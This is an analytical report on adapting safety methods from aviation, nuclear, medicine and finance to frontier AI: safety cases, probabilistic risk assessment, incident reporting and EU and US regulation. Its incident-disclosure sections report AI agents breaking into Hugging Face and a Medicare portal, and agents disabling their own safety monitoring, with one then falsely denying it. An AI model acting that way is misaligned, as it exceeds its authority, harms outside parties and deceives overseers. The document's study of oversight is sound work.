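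A model that works perfectly can also cause harm, as when somebody asks it for help with a weapon. In that case, the person building the application is the source of the danger and has no interest in adding safeguards. Only the model's developer can then add them, either in the model or in the service that provides it, and they must cover every use at once.

Training and testing are even harder to fit into this scheme. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anybody had built a product around them. The laboratory can fairly be treated as a system with a known use, which OpenAI should have assured like any other hazardous plant. UK AISI's changes follow this advice. But the laboratory's engineers have to set safeguards before they know what the new model can do, because the test is meant to find that out.

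Training also creates a common cause of failure that no single user can remove. If a thousand companies build safeguards around the same model, a flaw in it can test all of those safeguards in the same week. Even if each company has a good safety argument for its own system, nobody has one that covers many systems failing together.

Bloomfield and Rushby thought in 2025 that the largest dangers, such as AI taking control of society, were remote. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the kind of setting that their approach covers least, though it does not settle whether they were right. For tasks with a clear purpose and a checkable answer, companies should prefer assuring the use because it is the stronger method. For open-ended agents, developers need better evidence about the model as well as assurance of the use, because a guard that can't recognise every harmful action leaves safety partly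 dependent on the model itself.

### Predictions

If this analysis is right, the practices that AI companies and regulators have actually borrowed should show certain patterns:

- Methods that need a stated use should take hold in products built on models more than in assessments of the models themselves. A developer could prove this wrong by publishing a hazard analysis of a general-purpose model that still covered nearly all the serious incidents a year after release.
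- Companies that borrow another industry's safety grades should leave behind the failure rates attached to them, because they have no way to measure such rates for rare catastrophes. A grade with a measured rate behind it would count against this.
- Developers should move effort from tests before release to monitoring afterwards as models get better at recognising tests. If they don't, and their test results keep matching behaviour in use, then test recognition matters less than it now appears to.
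- Investigations, incident reports and pauses should need less adaptation than certification, since they require neither a complete list of hazards nor a design that stays the same. They do require somebody to notice the incident and to have a reason to report it, so they should work worst where a report mainly exposes its author to punishment.

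## Borrowed methods at frontier AI companies

In 2023, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it will handle and can prepare the right room in advance. But Anthropic has to train a model before it can find out which precautions the model needs, so a dangerous model may exist before anybody has graded it.

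Companies have since taken up safety cases and incident reporting, and researchers have offered them a version of the risk assessment used for reactors.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe:

- Inability: the model could not cause one even if it tried.
- Control: the safeguards around the model would stop it.
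- Trustworthiness: the model is capable of causing one, but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Development includes training, so a company would need to make this case before it had a product.

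Inability is the easiest of the four to argue, because the developer only has to test the model and show that it fails. But Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a test shows only the minimum a model can do. Testers who fail to get working malware out of a model may have asked in the wrong way. The argument also stops working as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had "saturated", meaning that the models scored too well for the tests to show a limit, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is. A developer in that position has to argue from control or trustworthiness, and so depends on monitors that capable models can sometimes evade and on tests that they can sometimes recognise as tests.

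Lee and colleagues describe another common argument, in which the developer compares the model with whatever people used before. It suits tasks with no agreed right answer, such as evaluating bids for a government contract, their case study. A developer might show that its system does no worse than officials did, but nobody ever certified that the officials' work was good enough. Comparing each model with its predecessor is riskier still. If each release is 10 per cent more dangerous than the last and nobody notices, the danger more than doubles after eight releases.

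Wisakanto and colleagues add that a developer can make its safety case easier to write by assuming a narrower setting than the one where people will use the model. This temptation exists in every industry, but a general-purpose model has no stated use to hold the developer to. Two years after the first proposals, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

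### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk processes to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The company then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened the security of its research computers and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones.

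On 28 September, the company published guidelines for such runs, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. Before starting or continuing a run, the team writes a safety argument. It covers how training discourages misbehaviour, how the isolated environment contains the model, and how monitoring would catch what gets through.
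2. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
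5. If a new problem undermines the argument, such as a newly discovered security hole, OpenAI immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. It also makes one of the Nimrod failures harder to repeat, because reviewers can't easily write a separate risk estimate without reading the original.

The automatic pause works like the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Borrowing it makes sense because a training run, unlike an airliner in flight, can be stopped safely. Its weak point is the number of alerts, because OpenAI wants monitors that miss as little as possible, and such monitors raise many false alarms. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and seriously misbehave in ten of them. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest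 produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 is real. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 84 hours of work a day. Staff who know that an unanswered alert will stop the run might start acknowledging alerts without investigating them. OpenAI can limit this by setting deadlines only for the most serious alerts, but then it relies on the monitor to rank them correctly.

The guidelines provide less independent oversight than a British regulator does, because everyone who can veto a training run works for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI tries to offset this by counting safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible, and by giving auditors and internal bodies such as its Safety and Security Committee access to the argument. Reviewers also need to know how much risk is too much. A British offshore inspector can ask whether the operator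 has reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but Bu describes no comparable standard for OpenAI's reviewers. Without one, three executives with vetoes might each use them at a different level of danger.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim that its documents already match those of older industries. It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to reach because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is a particular problem for training, because a team about to start a training run must write about a model that doesn't exist yet, while an engineer writing a safety case for a reactor can describe the reactor. Repeating the review during the run helps, because the team can then test what it has made so far.

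There is little evidence yet of how well the procedure works. OpenAI was still introducing it in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reported that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. The process is therefore probably more than a formality, but a slow review can still miss hazards.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which present an argument from evidence, as a safety case does, but rate several dangers at once for a period of months. The second, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to rud.is, two of its four ratings had worsened since February, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its assessment of the danger from known chemical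 and biological weapons after finding that a classifier, a program meant to detect dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months.

Process plants test their safeguards on a schedule to catch silent failures of this kind, such as the jammed shut-off valve. If Anthropic had tested the whole safeguard every month, a gap would have lasted about two weeks on average and a month at most, provided the test covered the kind of request that was getting through. Regular testing doesn't require failure rates or a theory of how the model works, so it should transfer from chemical plants more easily than calculating a SIL.

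The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. Willingness to publish bad news is a good sign, and BAE lacked it in the case of the Nimrod. But readers can check only what a company chooses to include.

The most disputed part of the August report was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were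 improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

The two figures measure different things and could both be right. Suppose progress went from 1 unit a month to 2, and AI accounts for 70 per cent of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.3 units a month, so AI multiplied it by

2 / 1.3 ≈ 1.5

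This assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the August figure was wrong. METR nevertheless concluded, in a separate review of the August report, that the report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

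Outside review clearly helped here, since readers of the August report alone would have had too low an estimate. But it has become harder for the public to check the reviewer. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) found the company's redactions justified on balance. The February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

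Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it may seem, since nuclear regulators also read documents that the public never sees. But a nuclear regulator who finds the secret evidence unconvincing can refuse permission, while METR can only publish its disagreement. METR did influence the February report, and it expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines described in its updated review (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the danger from agents they used internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

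### Who sets the limit

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written by Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable given the benefits. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, usually by testing for conditions defined in advance, and inspectors check them at the start and repeatedly afterwards. Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves, watching for a loosely defined condition that might lead to a loosely defined response. Some of this has since changed, because California and the European Union now impose legal duties on the largest developers.

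A typical AI threshold refers to what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a weapon, and uses that capability as a stand-in for harm. A canning factory uses the temperature of its cooker in the same way, which works because microbiologists have measured how many spores survive at each temperature. Nobody has measured how many deaths follow from a given score on a test of virology knowledge. A government that took over setting thresholds would have the authority that Özcan finds missing, but somebody would still have to make that measurement.

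Similarly, Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the companies' policies for using broad levels that group very different dangers together, and for treating building larger models as the default instead of requiring a reason for it. They want companies to estimate the risk itself.

### Probabilistic risk assessment, step by step

Wisakanto and colleagues took the method used for reactors and spacecraft and adapted it to AI in a spreadsheet that guides a team through the work. A team might use it to assess whether a model could help criminals shut down part of a power grid within the next year.

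1. The team picks one aspect of the system from a long list. The list covers the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. Here the team picks knowledge of cybersecurity.
2. It supposes that this aspect is as strong as it could plausibly be while the others stay the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. It considers harm from skill, such as an expert attack, and harm from incompetence, such as a faulty repair program that crashes the grid.
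3. It traces the chain of events forwards from the model to the harm, and backwards from the harm to its causes.
4. It grades the severity from 1 to 6, using reference points such as deaths and economic damage.
5. It estimates the probability of each link, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them. The result goes into one of nine bands, which mostly differ by a factor of ten or more.
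6. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.
7. Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that they can still justify.

For the power grid, the team might estimate a 10 per cent chance that a capable group tries to use the model, a 30 per cent chance that it gets past the safety filter, a 10 per cent chance that the attack then works, and a 10 per cent chance that the blackout lasts long enough to kill people:

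0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300

The 30 per cent could come from testers who tried to get past the filter, an example that the paper itself uses. But the result of such a test depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Somebody who can try ten times, with an independent 30 per cent chance each time, succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 per cent

The risk of a deadly blackout is then about 1 in 1,000. According to the paper, assessors should allow for the number of opportunities. This example shows how easily an accurate measurement can lead to a wrong estimate.

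The other three numbers are harder to get. Nuclear analysts have records of pump failures, but the chance that a criminal group will try something new is a matter of judgement. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 41 to 1 in 270,000. Independent errors would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about

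3^√4 = 9

Errors that come from the same optimism would not cancel out. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, and that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade the results. They use broad bands so that guesses aren't mistaken for measurements, and they require assessors to write down every assumption so that others can challenge it.

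The summary can also make the overall danger look too small, because it shows the highest risk level of any scenario and doesn't add the scenarios together. If a model could cause a similar disaster in 100 independent ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10 per cent, but the highest single figure would still be 1 in 1,000. A second table shows how many scenarios fall into each category, so a careful reader could notice this.

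Other researchers have quantified narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI adds to the risk in nine kinds of cyberattack, and breaks the increase down by cause. For instance, if AI let criminals launch twice as many attacks and raised their success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the number of successful attacks would quadruple. A bank that knew both figures could use them to decide whether to spend more on blocking attacks or on stopping the ones that get in. The researchers describe the work as an initial attempt.

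Such estimates are still unusual. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found limited research that explicitly gives risk measures for frontier AI, and some publications that mention scores with little or no explanation of where they come from. It also warns that simplified scores can encourage "premature closure", where people stop asking questions once they have a number. This happened with WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study.

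WASH-1400 also gives the best reason to try the method on AI, because its ranking of dangers held up better than its total. An AI company could use the grid example to find out which link is easiest to break, even if it doesn't believe the 1 in 3,300. For example, blocking an account after three failed attempts to get past the filter would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 97 to 66 per cent, if the attacker couldn't open new accounts. Nobody has yet shown that two teams using the spreadsheet on the same model would find the same scenarios. The paper describes an early version that was in its first user tests, so this would be a good time to check.

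### Incident disclosure

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

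In June, one of the agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The aviation reporting system that NASA runs is a useful standard for comparison:

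| | Aviation | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any pilot, controller or mechanic | The company |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The public, including regulators and lawyers |
| Reason to report quickly | Protection from a fine or suspension if the report arrives within ten days | Mainly reputation and legal duties |
| Warning to others at risk | NASA alerts the regulator or manufacturer if the danger is urgent | Two to four months in the Medicare case |
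| Access to the lessons | Newsletter and searchable database | Published cases |

OpenAI comes closest to aviation in the last row. United's warning never reached TWA, but any AI company can read OpenAI's account of how an agent misunderstood a routine instruction and check whether its own agents do the same. The 19 cases are useful for this, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because they include only the incidents OpenAI noticed and chose to publish.

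The delay in the Medicare case was the most serious departure from aviation practice. OpenAI may have spent some of that time discovering what its agent had done, since it also needed days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Better monitoring would shorten that part. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI's decision about when to tell the victim. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI is to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once an investigation ends. Employees can also ask for the original records during the investigation, which makes it harder for managers to hide awkward facts from them.

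Companies also have reason to fear disclosure. Australia's government responded to the breach by planning tighter rules, and other companies have probably noticed. A system like NASA's could reduce this fear if engineers could send confidential accounts of near misses to a body with no power over them or their employer. It would not have covered the Medicare breach, because aviation's protection excludes accidents, which independent investigators examine separately. An AI version would also need to handle accidents separately. Otherwise, a company that harmed somebody could gain immunity by reporting it promptly.

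### The case for borrowing now

Few of these practices have any record of preventing harm from AI, and companies could reasonably ask why they should adopt them. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that they would otherwise waste time reinventing what others already know. It recommends choosing the source industry by the kind of risk it faces:

- Finance deals with risks that change quickly. A bank makes one person responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee.
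- Cybersecurity deals with opponents. Its analysts assess the attacker and the defences separately.
- Large companies in general face many unrelated risks, and have both internal and external auditors look for weaknesses.
- Environmental agencies deal with harm to people outside the company, and combine evidence about different kinds of damage.

This is better than copying whichever industry has the best safety record, because it is based on what the two industries have in common. But each of the four industries resembles AI in only one respect, and a practice may depend on others that AI doesn't share. A bank's risk managers see profits and losses every day, so they soon learn about many of their mistakes. Even with that feedback, the risk committees at large banks did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. A manager responsible for the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would get no such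 feedback until it was too late.

The article also advises against learning from slow-changing industries, such as nuclear power. That advice is right for methods that depend on long service records, but a dissenting report or a scheduled test of a safeguard would work just as well on a product that changed every month. OpenAI's guidelines already combine practices from both kinds of industry. They name a leader responsible for each run, as a bank might, and require a written safety case, as a nuclear regulator would.

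The UK AI Security Institute has also chosen to start before the evidence is complete. On 12 October 2026, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks companies need most urgently and how it will help develop them. According to Short, railway standards recorded what good engineers had already been doing for years. AI companies have no such tradition to record, so the first versions of AI standards will contain more guesses and need more frequent revision.

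A dissenting report takes little enough effort that OpenAI can adopt it without much evidence that it works. But if the company uses the finished safety case to justify training a more dangerous model, it needs to know how good its reviewers are at finding mistakes. It could test them by writing a practice case with ten deliberate flaws, giving it to several dissenters who don't know what the flaws are, and counting how many each one finds.

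## Safety regulation modelled on other industries

AI companies still largely decide how safe a model has to be. Governments that want to influence that decision have turned to the laws they already use for toys, medicines, aircraft and nuclear sites. The most ambitious result is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and treats AI much as European law treats other products.

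### From a baby's rattle to a hiring program

A company that wants to sell a rattle in the EU goes through four steps:

1. It states the product's intended purpose, in this case a toy for babies.
2. It looks up the essential requirements, which the law puts in general terms. A toy for children under three must have no parts that could choke them.
3. It turns to a technical standard, in which a committee has translated the requirement into something measurable. The toy standard describes a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, and any part that fits completely inside it is too small.
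4. It checks that the rattle conforms, keeps the evidence and adds the CE mark. For some products, or where the maker hasn't followed a standard, an independent body has to do the check.

A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so an authority that objects has to show what is wrong. Politicians can require that products not choke babies and let experts on the throat decide the width of the cylinder used to test for small parts.

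For this arrangement to work, the maker must know what the product is for, since the small-parts rule doesn't apply to a chess set for adults. Somebody must also know how the measurement relates to the harm.

The AI Act applies the same steps to "high-risk" AI. This includes AI that performs a safety function in a product that already needs an independent check, such as a lift, and AI for certain listed uses, such as choosing between job applicants. The essential requirements for a hiring program include suitable training data, human oversight and an "appropriate level of accuracy". A standard has to define what level is appropriate, but there is no equivalent of the cylinder test for this. An employer can't count all of the program's mistakes, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

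### Rules for a model without a purpose

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It classified systems as high-risk by their intended purpose alone, so the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have had no high-risk duties. A small company that turned the chatbot into a hiring program would have had all of them, including a duty to document training data it had never seen.

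ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. The Act's opening provisions, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refer to AI systems and general-purpose models separately. Developers of these models must write technical documentation and tell the companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

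Lawmakers needed something to measure in place of a purpose, and chose the amount of computation that went into training. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations as

6 × N × D

N is the number of learned values in the model, and D is the number of word fragments it trains on. Training on 15 trillion word fragments takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model with 400 billion learned values, which is over the threshold, and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with 70 billion, which is under it.

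The threshold is as easy to apply as the toy cylinder, but nobody has linked it to a known harm, and it becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of skill halves every year, then in four years a model trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations will match one that only just crosses the threshold today, but the legal presumption of risk will not apply to it. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model, but only after it notices the problem.

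In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice. Until standards exist, developers can use it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company defines its own levels of risk, explains which it will accept, and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

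The code resembles a British safety case more than a toy standard, because the company makes the safety argument and the regulator judges it. Like a safety case, the code therefore depends on a skilled regulator.

Lawmakers have since found another way to regulate AI systems that have no stated purpose. In 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems intended to make such material, and also systems for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has no adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban by not stating a purpose. This works because everyone can recognise the harm in advance, which is not true of most of what a general-purpose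 model might do.

### Late standards and new deadlines

In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. According to the 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, the "delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The regulation therefore postpones the duties for high-risk AI. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the standards before the requirements apply.

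The original dates below come from *Article 113, EU AI Act*, and the new ones from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines on developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
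| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before companies selling hiring software would have had to comply with rules whose standards were not finished.

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models were not delayed, and ComplexDiscovery reported that its full enforcement role was on track for 2 August 2026. Since that date, the Office has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also puts the Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator can examine both the model and its use.

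The rules for general-purpose models came into effect first, although these models are the harder case. Those rules require less, because the code lets each company choose its own limit, while a standard for hiring programs has to set one limit that suits every company.

The Omnibus also makes the law depend more on what a provider says its product is for. An AI system now counts as performing a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance don't count. This saves makers of harmless comfort features a lot of work, but it also gives companies a reason to describe borderline features as conveniences.

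Independent bodies that already assess products such as lifts or medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the high-risk AI in those products until late January 2028. After that, they need a designation under the AI Act to continue. The temporary permission ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

### Approval on the model of medicines

Some proposals would require companies to get a government's permission before releasing a powerful AI model, just as drug companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. A drug company needs the FDA's consent even to begin testing on people. Testing usually starts with a few dozen volunteers, moves on to a few hundred patients and finishes with up to a few thousand. If the FDA then approves the drug, it does so for a particular illness.

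Even large drug trials can miss rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Regulators can accept this uncertainty because doctors keep watching for side effects after approval, and because an unexpected one harms patients a few at a time. If an AI model's rare failure is catastrophic, monitoring after release may not detect it until the catastrophe has happened.

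In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identify four places where the model fits badly:

- The product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed formula, but a developer can update a model or give it new tools after approval.
- Nobody can put sensible odds on some of the harms, or even list them.
- The harm can spread. A bad drug hurts those who take it, while an agent can attack people who have never used AI.
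- Many companies contribute to the final product, so it's unclear which of them should seek approval.

They do not rule out approval. They suggest that lighter kinds of regulation and better tests could first provide some of the missing knowledge.

Approval at release would also come too late for dangers that arise during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The FDA's control over trials may therefore be more useful to copy than its final decision. The AI equivalent would be a permit for large training runs or risky tests.

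US legislators have proposed making agencies with nuclear experience responsible for evaluating AI systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would require approval before release, through a process run by the Department of Energy. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system based on its test results. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists another bill, introduced in July 2026, that would create an evaluation programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons.

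### Aviation's layers and nuclear hazard levels

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, takes civil aviation as a model for AI safety regulation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She pointed out that thousands of standards cover everything from building aircraft to running airports, and that without them neither passengers nor crew would board. She expects AI to need similar standards "in time to come" and accepts that its safeguards are still taking shape.

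Her argument about trust explains why an airline wants strict rules, but it applies only partly to AI. A nervous passenger can take the train, but a patient whose hospital loses its records to another company's AI agent never chose to use that agent. The developer may therefore keep its customers even if outsiders bear the danger. Aviation's standards also draw on decades of operating similar designs, experience that AI developers don't have.

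*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US policy paper, proposes that government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each. The levels are modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which Anthropic had already imitated. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and agencies would have six months to publish them.

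The nuclear categories work because danger depends on quantities that people can weigh. The department sets a limit for each radioactive substance, and a site adds up how much of each limit it has reached. Suppose the limits for the next category are 100 grams of one substance and 10 kilograms of another. A site with 60 grams and 5 kilograms has

60/100 + 5/10 = 1.1

A combination of two radioactive substances can belong in the higher category even if each is below its own limit. Adding them together makes sense because physicists can convert each substance into a dose of radiation. There is no common unit for skill at hacking and knowledge of biological viruses.

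People have not agreed on what the scale should cover. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contrasts China's national framework, which sorts risks by whether they arise within AI, from its application or from its wider effects, with company frameworks based on what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues consider it unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. Europe's standards for hiring software were still late after more than three years, so six months is very little time to produce a scale that has to cover loss of control. The agencies could publish something by then, but it would probably be a list of capabilities with the dangers ranked by judgement.

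The US paper also proposes putting federal examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would see safeguards while developers were still building the model, and they could start work without a finished scale. For military AI, the paper recommends risk assessments and independent tests like those for weapons. This part should transfer more easily than the rest, because an armed force buys a system for a stated mission and can test it for that mission.

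### Duties to report incidents

California chose to collect evidence before setting detailed safety requirements for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and then follow their own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to a dilemma. Rules written too early may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting leaves people unprotected. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

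Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general, rather than the emergency office, handles fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. NASA's aviation safety reporting system also separates receiving reports from punishing violations, but SB 53 does so less completely because companies gain no immunity by reporting.

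The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model also counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When one of OpenAI's agents breached the Australian Medicare portal, nobody was reported hurt, so the law may not have required a report. Any report would have gone to California rather than Australia.

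A law that concentrates on injuries will leave out most near misses, and reports of near misses proved the most useful in aviation. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how officials should sort the reports. Sorting matters because reports can pile up faster than anyone can read them, as they did in England's health service.

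The EU's code of practice has shorter deadlines. A developer that signed it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system for the United States in which developers would notify a federal agency of incidents and the agency would then help change the company's safety procedures. The proposal borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where an investigation can lead to an order as well as a report.

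### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain has a respected testing body, UK AISI, but no law on frontier AI safety. UK AISI sees models before release only if their developers agree. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined what was missing. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. It also lists the absence of powers to examine models and stop releases, control over training and internal use, compulsory incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers.

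The committee compares five approaches and concludes that each has limits if the government relies on it alone:

| Approach | Where it would struggle |
|---|---|
| Targeted laws against known risks | New capabilities that nobody has legislated for |
| A general duty on developers to prevent harm | Deciding what a developer should have foreseen |
| Digital rights, with remedies for people who suffer harm | Disasters too large for compensation |
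| Making harmful misuse a crime | Agents that cause harm without a criminal user |
| An international convention | Slow negotiation, and states that refuse to join |

Of the approaches in the table, a general duty is the closest to what Britain already does. Offshore inspectors can judge what is reasonably practicable by comparing one platform with another, but an inspector of AI developers would have only a handful to compare, most of them in the United States or China. The committee includes a convention because it recognises that most of the leading developers are therefore outside British jurisdiction.

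Most of the ten gaps concern powers rather than measurements. Parliament could give UK AISI a legal right to examine models without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. It would need to decide that first if it wanted to require proof of safety before release, because otherwise nobody would know what the proof had to show.

### Whether the knowledge has to come first

One view is that regulators can't certify what nobody knows how to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements of a proposed US federal framework, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The supply of qualified assessors depends on these methods too. A certificate issued without them could lead people to trust a model more than the evidence justifies.

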